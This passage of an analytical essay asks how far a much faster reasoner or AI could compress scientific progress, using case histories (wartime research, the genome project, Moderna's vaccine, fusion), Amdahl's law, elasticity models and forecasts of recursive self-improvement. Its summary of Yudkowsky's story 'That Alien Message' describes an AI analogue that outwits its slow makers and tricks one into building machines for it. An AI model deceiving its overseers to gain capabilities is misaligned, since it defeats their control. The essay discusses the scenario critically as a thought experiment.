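The lasting effects are easier to measure. Gross and Sampat compared patents across technologies and counties. Before the war, patents had been growing at the same rate in the places that would later receive a lot of OSRD money as in the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded places were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with no funding. In the Massachusetts county that includes MIT, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back almost to their old level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level. Later government money does not seem to explain the growth. Firms and inventors apparently moved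 to places where others in their field were already working.

An inventor who moves from Ohio to Massachusetts widens the gap between the two states without inventing anything extra, so the national gain was probably smaller than the local one. War work also displaced other research, which patents don't measure. By autumn 1941 OSRD research already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists, and nobody knows what they would have discovered otherwise. There is strong evidence that wartime money turned American invention towards electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that it made science as a whole go faster.

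### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its planners told Congress that the work would last until the end of 2005 and cost about $3 billion. NHGRI, the American institute that led the project, announced in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) that the work had finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion (both costs are in 1991 dollars). Taking 12.5 years instead of 15 is a compression factor of 1.2. But the 15 years were a guess, and a cautious guess would have produced the same factor without anyone working faster.

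In material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the genome project as an example of intelligent people continually noticing and removing bottlenecks. They add that most of the genome was mapped in the final two years, with improved methods.

The methods did improve. Machines of the time could read only several hundred letters of DNA at once, so researchers broke it into fragments, read them and fitted them together by their overlaps. The public project began by cutting the genome into long pieces, growing each one in bacteria and working out their order. Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, explain that this made assembly easier but required a massive amount of laboratory work. A rival company, Celera, broke up the whole genome at once and used a computer to assemble it. Many people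 thought this was too risky for such a large genome, but it produced a draft. Replacing laboratory work with computation in this way is what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Much faster sequencing machines also arrived in 1998, and the public project's coverage of the genome then rose from about 10 to 90 per cent in about fifteen months.

Those fifteen months ended in June 2000, almost three years before the project did, so the claim about the final two years is wrong for the genome as a whole. It is closer to true for highly accurate "finished" sequence. Only 28 per cent of the draft had reached that standard by June 2000, and researchers spent the remaining time correcting the draft and reducing the number of gaps from more than 150,000 to fewer than 400.

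The saving of $300 million is also doubtful. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a later fact sheet, says precise accounting was difficult and puts the cost close to the original $3 billion. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about $3.8 billion from 1988 to 2003, without adjusting for inflation, and most of that paid for things other than human sequencing. American spending rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, so the people who removed the bottlenecks also had growing budgets.

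They could not remove one bottleneck. About 8 per cent of the genome stayed unread until 2022, mostly because it consists of long repeats. One stretch of about 45,000 letters occurs hundreds of times, in rows of nearly identical copies. A fragment only a few hundred letters long could have come from almost any copy, so no amount of reasoning could work out the order of the fragments from their sequences alone.

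Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, solved this with two newer kinds of machine. One read about 20,000 letters at a time with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, accurate enough to tell similar copies apart. The other made many more errors but read over 100,000 letters at a time, enough to span several copies. The team also chose a cell line whose two sets of chromosomes are almost identical, so they did not have to separate the mother's version from the father's. Even so, three of the five rows of the 45,000-letter repeat were too long to put in order, and the published sequence contains only a model of them.

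Reading the entire genome took 32 years instead of 15 if we count to 2022, though that is a harsh standard because the missing parts contain few genes. A better designer might also have shortened the wait for new machines. The biologist David Deamer sketched the idea of reading DNA by pulling it through a tiny pore in 1989, but the first commercial device didn't reach users until 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that clever people can remove bottlenecks, but in this example it happened quickly for laboratory labour and slowly for instruments.

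### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna had finalised its vaccine design by 13 January, according to Gigafact. The US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
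| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Testing and shipping it | 7–24 February | 17 | 5% |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 | 6% |
| Small trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 37% |
| Review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |

*Days and shares are arithmetic from the dates. The small trials continued after the large one began.*

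Trials took 76 per cent of the time. If a capable reasoner had produced the design instantly, the whole process would have taken 340 days, for a compression factor of 1.006.

The large trial gave half of about 30,400 volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, and then the researchers had to wait for some of them to catch COVID-19. If the two groups are the same size, the vaccine's efficacy is roughly

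1 − (cases among the vaccinated)/(cases among the rest).

With one case among the vaccinated and four among the rest, the estimated efficacy is 75 per cent. But a useless vaccine would produce a split at least that favourable about 19 per cent of the time, as often as five coin tosses give no more than one head. Moderna therefore planned its final analysis for 151 cases, as FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) describes. By 7 November there were 95 cases, 5 of them among the vaccinated, for an efficacy of about 94 per cent. Two weeks later there were 196. More cases had appeared in those two weeks than in all the earlier months of the trial, so the worsening epidemic helped Moderna finish early.

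More volunteers would also have brought the cases sooner, but part of the wait did not depend on the number of volunteers. They received their two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to be observed for two months after the second dose, which makes about three months in total. Officials wanted the two months because harmful effects of vaccines generally begin within six weeks, and because they wanted to know whether protection would last. Some scientists proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. This would have removed the wait for infections, but researchers would still have had to check thousands of people for uncommon side effects.

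In January, nobody had good grounds for being certain enough of the design to skip the trials. The German company CureVac also made a vaccine from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. CureVac's vaccine encoded nearly the same viral protein as Moderna's, but in 2021 its efficacy was found to be only about 48 per cent.

Money helped mainly by letting people do things at the same time. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the American government's auditors, GAO, on the federal vaccine programme, describes how companies overlapped their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they had results. The government also backed several types of vaccine. GAO says more than 65 per cent of candidates normally fail. If six candidates each had an independent 65 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all six failing would be about 8 per cent (0.65⁶).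 The real risk was probably higher, because most of the candidates relied on the same viral protein.

Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or longer, so 342 days gives a compression factor of at least 11 if the clock starts in January 2020. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, told Congress that the company had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and on mRNA since 2010 (*Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge*, 2021). It had already identified the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, as a good target. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter mRNA so that the body reacts less violently to it. By 2017 other researchers had found that two small changes hold a coronavirus spike in the shape it has before it enters a cell, which improves the vaccine. Counted from 2010, Moderna's vaccine took about as long as vaccines usually do, and in the two days of design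 the company mostly applied what others had already worked out.

### Cancer and fusion

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and put men on the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke.

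Cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 nobody knew which genes go wrong in them. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws. The money paid for useful discoveries, some of them unplanned. Researchers looking for viruses that cause human cancer found few, but in 1976 a group studying a chicken virus showed that its cancer gene came from a normal gene in healthy cells. This changed how biologists understood the disease, though treatments based on such genes took another two decades or more. A capable reasoner in 1971 might have guessed that normal genes were involved, but would have needed experiments to find out which ones.

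Controlled fusion is harder to explain this way, because physicists understood its basic principle from the start. Light nuclei release energy when they join, as the hydrogen bomb demonstrated in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the process within two decades. By 1957 John Lawson had published how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, to yield more energy than it takes in. Experimenters then found that turbulence carried heat away much faster than they expected. Larger machines hold heat longer, so testing a new idea properly often meant building a larger machine, which could take a decade.

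In December 2022 an American laser experiment produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the public.

Supporters of fusion reply that nobody has really tried a crash programme. An American plan of 1976 set out several levels of funding, of which the highest would have led to a demonstration reactor by about 1990 and the lowest would never have led to one. By the 1980s actual spending had fallen below the lowest level. This is a reasonable objection to using fusion as proof that money doesn't help. But ITER, an international reactor in France that has received many billions, was due to start in 2016 and is now due to begin research in 2034.

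### Why some programmes went faster

The teams that built the bomb, sequenced the genome and developed the vaccine all started from a principle they understood and had a clear end point. The bomb and vaccine programmes also pursued several approaches at once. At Oak Ridge, engineers built three enrichment plants, each using a different process. None was good enough alone, so in 1945 they fed the product of one plant into the next. Cancer researchers had many approaches to pursue, but no known principle to start from and no single end point.

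Fusion had a known principle, several competing designs and a clear goal, but progress was still slow, so these features are not enough to make research fast. It seems to matter more whether each difficult step has already worked on a small scale. By 1942 physicists had separated tiny amounts of uranium-235 and made specks of plutonium, so most of the remaining work was scaling up. Fusion researchers had no small machine that worked. The rule isn't perfect, since the army started building one of its uranium plants before anyone had made a suitable filter for it.

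Wartime penicillin is a useful test because two approaches to making the drug received funding at the same time. Companies already knew that mould makes penicillin, and they learned to grow the mould in huge tanks. OSRD also supported attempts to synthesise the drug chemically, which Gross and Sampat list among its failures. John Sheehan at MIT achieved the synthesis only in 1957, after about nine years of work with a much smaller group.

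Successful programmes look more impressive than they should because governments choose problems that already look solvable. OSRD's first condition was that a project would help win the current war, so it preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for a later war. Problems likely to take twenty years are therefore missing from the comparison. And when a programme starts just after someone finds the last missing idea, people can credit the money for speed that the idea made possible.

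Crash programmes can fall short when the problem is harder, as the search for an HIV vaccine shows. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and foundations have since spent billions of dollars on the search, and some of the institutions involved later helped produce the COVID-19 vaccines. But more than forty years later, no HIV vaccine has been licensed. The virus mutates very quickly, and people almost never clear the infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy.

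## Models and forecasts of how far faster thinking speeds research

Governments that ran crash programmes could hire more staff and buy more equipment, but they could not obtain a reasoner much more capable than the people already at work. Economists and forecasters have tried to calculate how much such a reasoner would speed up research. The simplest calculation requires only one fact about a field, the share of its time spent on thinking.

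### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 60 of them thinking, which includes reading, planning and calculating, and 40 waiting for experiments to finish. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 60 days shrink to about an hour and a half. The project then takes just over 40 days, about 2.5 times faster than before. Making the thinking a million times faster would save at most another hour and a half.

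Let p be the share of the time spent thinking, and s the factor by which thinking speeds up. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. However large s becomes, the gain stays below 1/(1 − p).

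| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

*Speed-up of the whole project; arithmetic, rounded.*

A tenfold gain therefore needs p to be at least 0.9, however fast the thinking. When p is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the maximum gain. The maximum for a field that spends 95 per cent of its time thinking is twice that for a field that spends 90 per cent, and nobody keeps records that could distinguish the two.

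The law assumes that people do not think while they wait. If they do, the gain is even smaller, because some of their thinking was not delaying the research. The law also assumes that a faster thinker needs exactly the same experiments as a slower one, which is much harder to believe.

### Thinking in place of experiments

Imagine a chemist looking for a compound that kills a parasite. One in 20 of her guesses works, so she needs 20 tests on average. A better theory that raised her success rate to one in five would cut the tests to five. If the tests used to take 40 of the project's 100 days, they now take 10. With nearly instant thinking as well, the project is ten times faster, although p was only 0.6. In general, if experiments take m times less time than before, the speed-up is

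1/((1 − p)/m + p/s).

Even a researcher who always guesses right must test each guess. If 65 per cent of vaccine candidates fail, a developer who always picked one that worked would run about a third as many programmes to get the same number of vaccines, but each would still need its trials. A better reasoner might also shorten the trials by finding drugs with larger effects. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many.

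Faster thinking could also lead to more experiments. If the chemist got 1,000 promising compounds from her new theory instead of 20, she might test them all.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Let T be the amount of thinking, E the amount of experiment and R the rate of progress, all measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1. Then

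R = (a T^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where a is the share of research spending that now goes on thinking. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper compared with experiments, researchers who spend their money well will do about σ per cent more thinking per experiment.

When σ is 0, research needs thinking and experiments in a fixed ratio, so extra thinking without extra experiments adds nothing. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with a share of spending in place of a share of time. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = T^a E^(1−a), and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, as long as there are some. When σ is above 1, researchers could manage without experiments.

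The next table shows what happens if thinking increases a thousandfold and the amount of experiment stays the same.

| Share of spending on thinking | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 63 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 330 | 710 |

*Speed-up of research; arithmetic, rounded.*

A capable reasoner might make a field that spends 60 per cent of its money on thinking go 1.5 times faster or 63 times faster, depending on σ. A good estimate of σ would be more useful for predicting the speedup than knowing whether the reasoner thinks a hundred or a million times faster than people do.

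### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the decline in research productivity, thinks σ is low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same function with a very large number of tasks instead of two inputs. With σ below 1, every task is a weak link that can limit total output. Even if machines did all the tasks but one infinitely well, output would still be finite.

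They derive a formula for the most that an economy can gain this way. If tasks that account for a share a of all spending become infinitely productive, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, which means that doing more of one task makes up for little of the shortfall in another. At that value, doing all software work infinitely well would raise American output by less than 1 per cent, since software is about 2 per cent of the economy. Doing the same for all work that someone could do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

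Research is part of their model too. Machines take over tasks in producing ideas as well as goods, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If this continues at the pace of the past 70 years, economic growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income presumably means that the economy has by then outgrown the model.)

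These numbers are uncertain. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output after 40 years was 19 per cent above its old trend. In the later draft, it is 13 per cent above trend in 2060. Jones and Tonetti estimated the past pace of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

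The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the argument but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because it assumes automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between AI researchers, who expect large effects within years or decades, and economists, who expect bottlenecks to hold growth back.

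How much faster thinking speeds up science depends largely on which tasks are the weak links. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That is true of most software, but deciding what to test is thinking, and a capable reasoner would do it better than people do. The weak links that would slow such a reasoner are tasks that involve no thinking, such as growing cells or following patients for two months after a second dose.

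Agrawal and colleagues divide research into finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test and testing it. They multiply the productivity of these four stages to get the productivity of science. A weak stage therefore lowers the total but does not cap it, as it would under Amdahl's law. If having ideas became a thousand times more productive, science would too, even with testing unchanged. Their forecast for AI is modest mainly because they assume that human judgment will remain indispensable for the next ten years or so, especially where data are scarce. They would count a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent as transformational.

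In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) considers research field by field, from cancer treatments to software design. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Treating fields separately is sensible because the share of tasks AI can perform must be close to 1 in mathematics but is close to 0 in a long-term study of ageing.

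### Estimates of the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for σ comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers across whole industries. One review of those studies gives an average of 0.3, and more recent studies give ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If a field spends 60 per cent of its money on thinking, values from 0.3 to 0.7 would mean that a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks is at the low end of this range, because firms can also move tasks from people to machines, which makes people and machines look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

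They also offer evidence from computing. When σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on an input as it becomes abundant. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. So in the economy as a whole, calculation has been a poor substitute for other inputs.

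None of this measures how well thought replaces experiment in a laboratory. The closest attempt concerns research on AI itself, where an experiment is usually a trial run on many computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in prices to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers and computing power for each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as the models do. If methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers cannot save computing power by running small tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would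 make with twice the researchers, twice the computers or both.

The elasticity probably also depends on how long people have to adjust. A laboratory that doubles its staff still has the same microscopes, and the same queue for them, a week later. Over ten years, the extra people can redesign the work, as Celera did with genome sequencing. Estimates based on short-run changes are therefore likely to be too low for a question about decades, though nobody knows by how much.

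### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

So far s has been a fixed number, but it could keep growing if AI systems help build better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computers.

They treat improvement as a loop with three steps. A better training method produces a more capable model from the same computing power, the more capable model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better methods. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output for a 1 per cent change in its input. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

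Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled every year. One per cent more effort has therefore gone with about 1 per cent more efficiency, an elasticity of 1. For the capability of models they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and past models suggest an elasticity of about 6.5. The unknown number, x, is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index. The condition is

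1 × 6.5 × x > 1,

so x must be more than about 0.15. Put another way, each extra point must add about 15 per cent to research effort.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent a point, which comes from spreading a fourfold productivity gain evenly over 16 points (ln 4/16). Engineers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude made them four times as productive, and the score of Anthropic's models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on such work was not clearly above zero. The product of the elasticities is then about 0.56. A 10 per cent improvement in methods would lead to a further 5.6 per cent, then about 3 per cent and so on, and the total would level off at roughly 23 per cent.

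This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and if the true gain was twofold, the estimate would fall to 4 per cent a point. But they also think the effect per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of these researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

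*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, the ratio of the two has a threshold at 1, above which improvements multiply. A company could cross that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also make rapid progress without crossing it, for example by buying more computers.

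Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. If training a model involves two processes and AI reduces the computation needed for only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all of the total, just as waiting does in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI may accelerate first at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and much less at messier work.

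In most sciences, the feedback would raise s, the speed of thinking, without making experiments faster. Researchers who spend 60 per cent of their time thinking already get most of the possible gain when they think ten times faster. Feedback would help them more if it also improved judgment about which experiments to run, or if AI companies earned enough from it to pay for many new laboratories.

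### The forecasts

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He also lists five things that could limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, including cells and animals; missing data; systems too complex or chaotic to predict; laws, habits and other human constraints; and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits in time, but not the laws of physics.

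Agrawal and colleagues quote similar claims from other heads of AI companies, but warn that optimism helps such companies raise money. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that anyone in 2035 should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. Altman's forecast is about how much thinking will be available, so it can't be used to estimate p.

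Among the sceptics, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise the productivity of the American economy by at most 0.55 per cent over ten years. His estimate left out any revolution in how science works, because he thought such large advances were unlikely within the decade. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will grow as explosively as some people expect.

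Cunningham and colleagues report an August 2025 survey about AI research. Experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, estimated the chance that "effective compute" would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

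| Forecast | Date | Compression factor | Assumption about experiments | Lowest p implied | If p is 0.6, experiments must take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, biology | October 2024 | about 10 (5 to 20) | some must run in series, but better methods shorten many | 0.9 (0.8 to 0.95) | a quarter of the time (a half to an eighth) |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, technology | March 2025 | more than 10 | they slow physics and drugs more than mathematics | more than 0.9 | less than a quarter |
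| Hassabis, drug design | 2025 | more than 10 | unclear whether the ten years include trials | more than 0.9 | less than a quarter |
| Survey, AI research | August 2025 | 3 by 2029, with a chance of 8 to 20% | trial runs on computers | 0.67 | five-sixths |
| Acemoglu, economy | 2024 | no large change to science within ten years | not part of the estimate | none | no change needed |
| Thorstad, machine intelligence | 2024 | none given | not part of the argument | none | no change needed |

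*The last two columns are arithmetic. The lowest p assumes instant thinking and unchanged experiments.*

The forecasters do not believe the implied values of p. Amodei does not think that biologists spend 90 per cent of their time thinking, and he expects AI to run and improve experiments as well as plan them. The last column represents his view better. His prediction requires experiments to take a quarter of the time they do now if biologists spend 60 per cent of their time thinking, or a seventh if they spend only 30 per cent. This seems possible for much laboratory work, where choosing a good experiment can save years of bad ones. It is much harder for clinical trials, which took about three-quarters of the time in Moderna's very fast vaccine programme. Hassabis's forecast of weeks is plausible for choosing a molecule but not for showing that it is safe.

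The case histories suggest lower values of p. If the compression factor is F, a capable reasoner would have saved a share 1 − 1/F of the time. This share was about 54 per cent for the route from Planck's formula to wave mechanics, 44 per cent for LIGO, about 21 per cent for the Large Hadron Collider and under 1 per cent for the vaccine, counting from the publication of the virus's sequence. None is close to 90 per cent, even though several of these estimates were generous.

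But each of those estimates is for speeding up one project while the rest of the world stays the same. LIGO's designers had to wait for better lasers and mirrors, which other researchers were developing at the usual pace. If every field sped up together, many of the things each one waits for would arrive sooner, though researchers would still have to wait for factories, tunnels and human bodies. MacAskill and Moorhouse are forecasting such a general acceleration, so a tenfold gain is less far-fetched than the single cases suggest.

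Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes an earlier step, the rapid growth of machine intelligence. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need exceptionally strong evidence and lack it. He argues that rapid growth often levels off and that good ideas get harder to find. He cites a 1960 calculation in which extrapolating past growth made the world's population infinite in 2026.

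This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to a tenfold compression of science, which needs nothing so extreme. With p at 0.9, thinking 100 times faster makes research 9.2 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster. Thorstad could be right about the explosion, and most of the compressed century Amodei describes could still happen, provided that experiments can be made short enough.

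## Thought experiments about an ideal reasoner

How long research has to wait for experiments depends partly on how much a reasoner can learn from data it already has. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

### A message from the stars

The story is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, a star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and astronomers record the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The flickering stops after a month and a half. The 4,194,304 recorded changes turn out to form a grid, like the pixels of a picture.

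After thinking about the grid for ten years, people are left with two theories. The grid either shows objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat surface, or comes from a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change colour according to a simple rule. When the stars start flickering again, the first 128 changes, which take about two minutes, rule out the leading automata. Physicists have to revise their equations when a third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate, but the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

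The humans represent an AI and the slow-witted aliens who send the grids its makers. Each grid is one frame of a video. While three days pass for the aliens, people on Earth have half a billion years to study them, outwit them and trick one of them into building machines for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a perfectly rational superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's theory. It might think of general relativity from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

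A story can't be evidence of how much a better reasoner could discover, since its author decides which theory is right. Even in this story, a planet full of geniuses lacks the data to choose between two theories for ten years, and can choose only after receiving two more minutes of data.

### How many bits a theory takes

Suppose N hypotheses are equally likely. A yes-or-no answer can be expected to halve the list at best, so finding the right one takes about log₂ N answers, or bits. Yudkowsky puts the figure at about 27 bits for 100 million hypotheses in *Einstein's Arrogance*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A billion hypotheses take about 30 bits. A webcam normally records 24 bits per pixel, so three frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits. The video therefore seems to hold far more information than anyone needs to choose a law of physics.

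Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program as a possible source of the data. A program's starting weight halves with each added bit of length, so simpler explanations get more weight at first. The method then discards programs whose output disagrees with the data. No real machine can do this, because it would take unlimited computing power.

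Yudkowsky acknowledges some limits himself. Repeating a message adds no information, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. The lack of correlation is the main problem for the apple. To compare two laws, A and B, a reasoner calculates

odds after the video = odds before × P(video if A is true)/P(video if B is true).

The base-2 logarithm of the last fraction is the number of bits of evidence the video provides for A over the other law. If both laws predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, even if the video contains millions of bits of data.

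### What a falling apple shows

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made this objection in detail in 2023. The reply grants that a superintelligence could work out from two frames that a turning apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. Markings near the apple's centre shift more than markings near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. But later frames add less and less, because they mostly show the same constant acceleration. Extra pixels don't necessarily help either, since even a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing useful with the lens cap on.

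According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but the video doesn't show this. Two apples falling side by side seem to go straight down, not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do accelerate towards each other, but only at about 0.03 billionths of a metre per second squared (titotal's figure is ten times too small), and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder.

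The table shows how much various effects change the position of such an apple after it falls one metre, if each camera pixel covers a millimetre.

| Effect | Change in position | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Air resistance | about 3 millimetres | 3 |
| Gravity getting stronger on the way down | 50 nanometres | 0.00005 |
| General relativity | 0.7 nanometres | 0.0000007 |
| A second apple half a metre away | 0.003 nanometres | 0.000000003 |

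*Arithmetic, rounded. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.*

The figure for general relativity comes from the fraction GM/(Rc²), about 7 in 10 billion, where G is Newton's constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Even a perfect camera would not reveal the difference, because the fall would look the same as a Newtonian fall on a planet with a slightly different mass, and the reasoner doesn't know the planet's mass.

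Many other laws fit the frames. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, titotal suggests, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. That is less of an obstacle than titotal makes it out to be, since a sensible reasoner would expect the world to continue outside the frame. But the reasoner still could not tell whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance or the cube. A webcam would not capture the attraction between objects in a room by accident. To measure it in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

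The post also includes a trick. It shows a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and invites readers to think how a superintelligence could derive general relativity from them. Both pictures are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

### Thinking of a theory and believing it

In titotal's reading, Yudkowsky meant that the superintelligence would think Newton's law very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of the apple and one of grass. But Yudkowsky wrote only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, and he allowed that it might find Newton's theory more likely. He did not write that the frames would give it a reason to believe general relativity.

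The weaker claim is plausible. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before physicists had a use for it, and an ideal reasoner could presumably do the same. Suppose the program for general relativity is 20 bits longer than the program for Newton's theory. It then starts out about a million times less likely and stays that way for as long as both fit the frames, but it never leaves the list. (The 20 bits are invented. The real difference depends on the language of the programs. In the notation of curved geometry Einstein's equation takes one short line, and written out in full it becomes ten long ones.)

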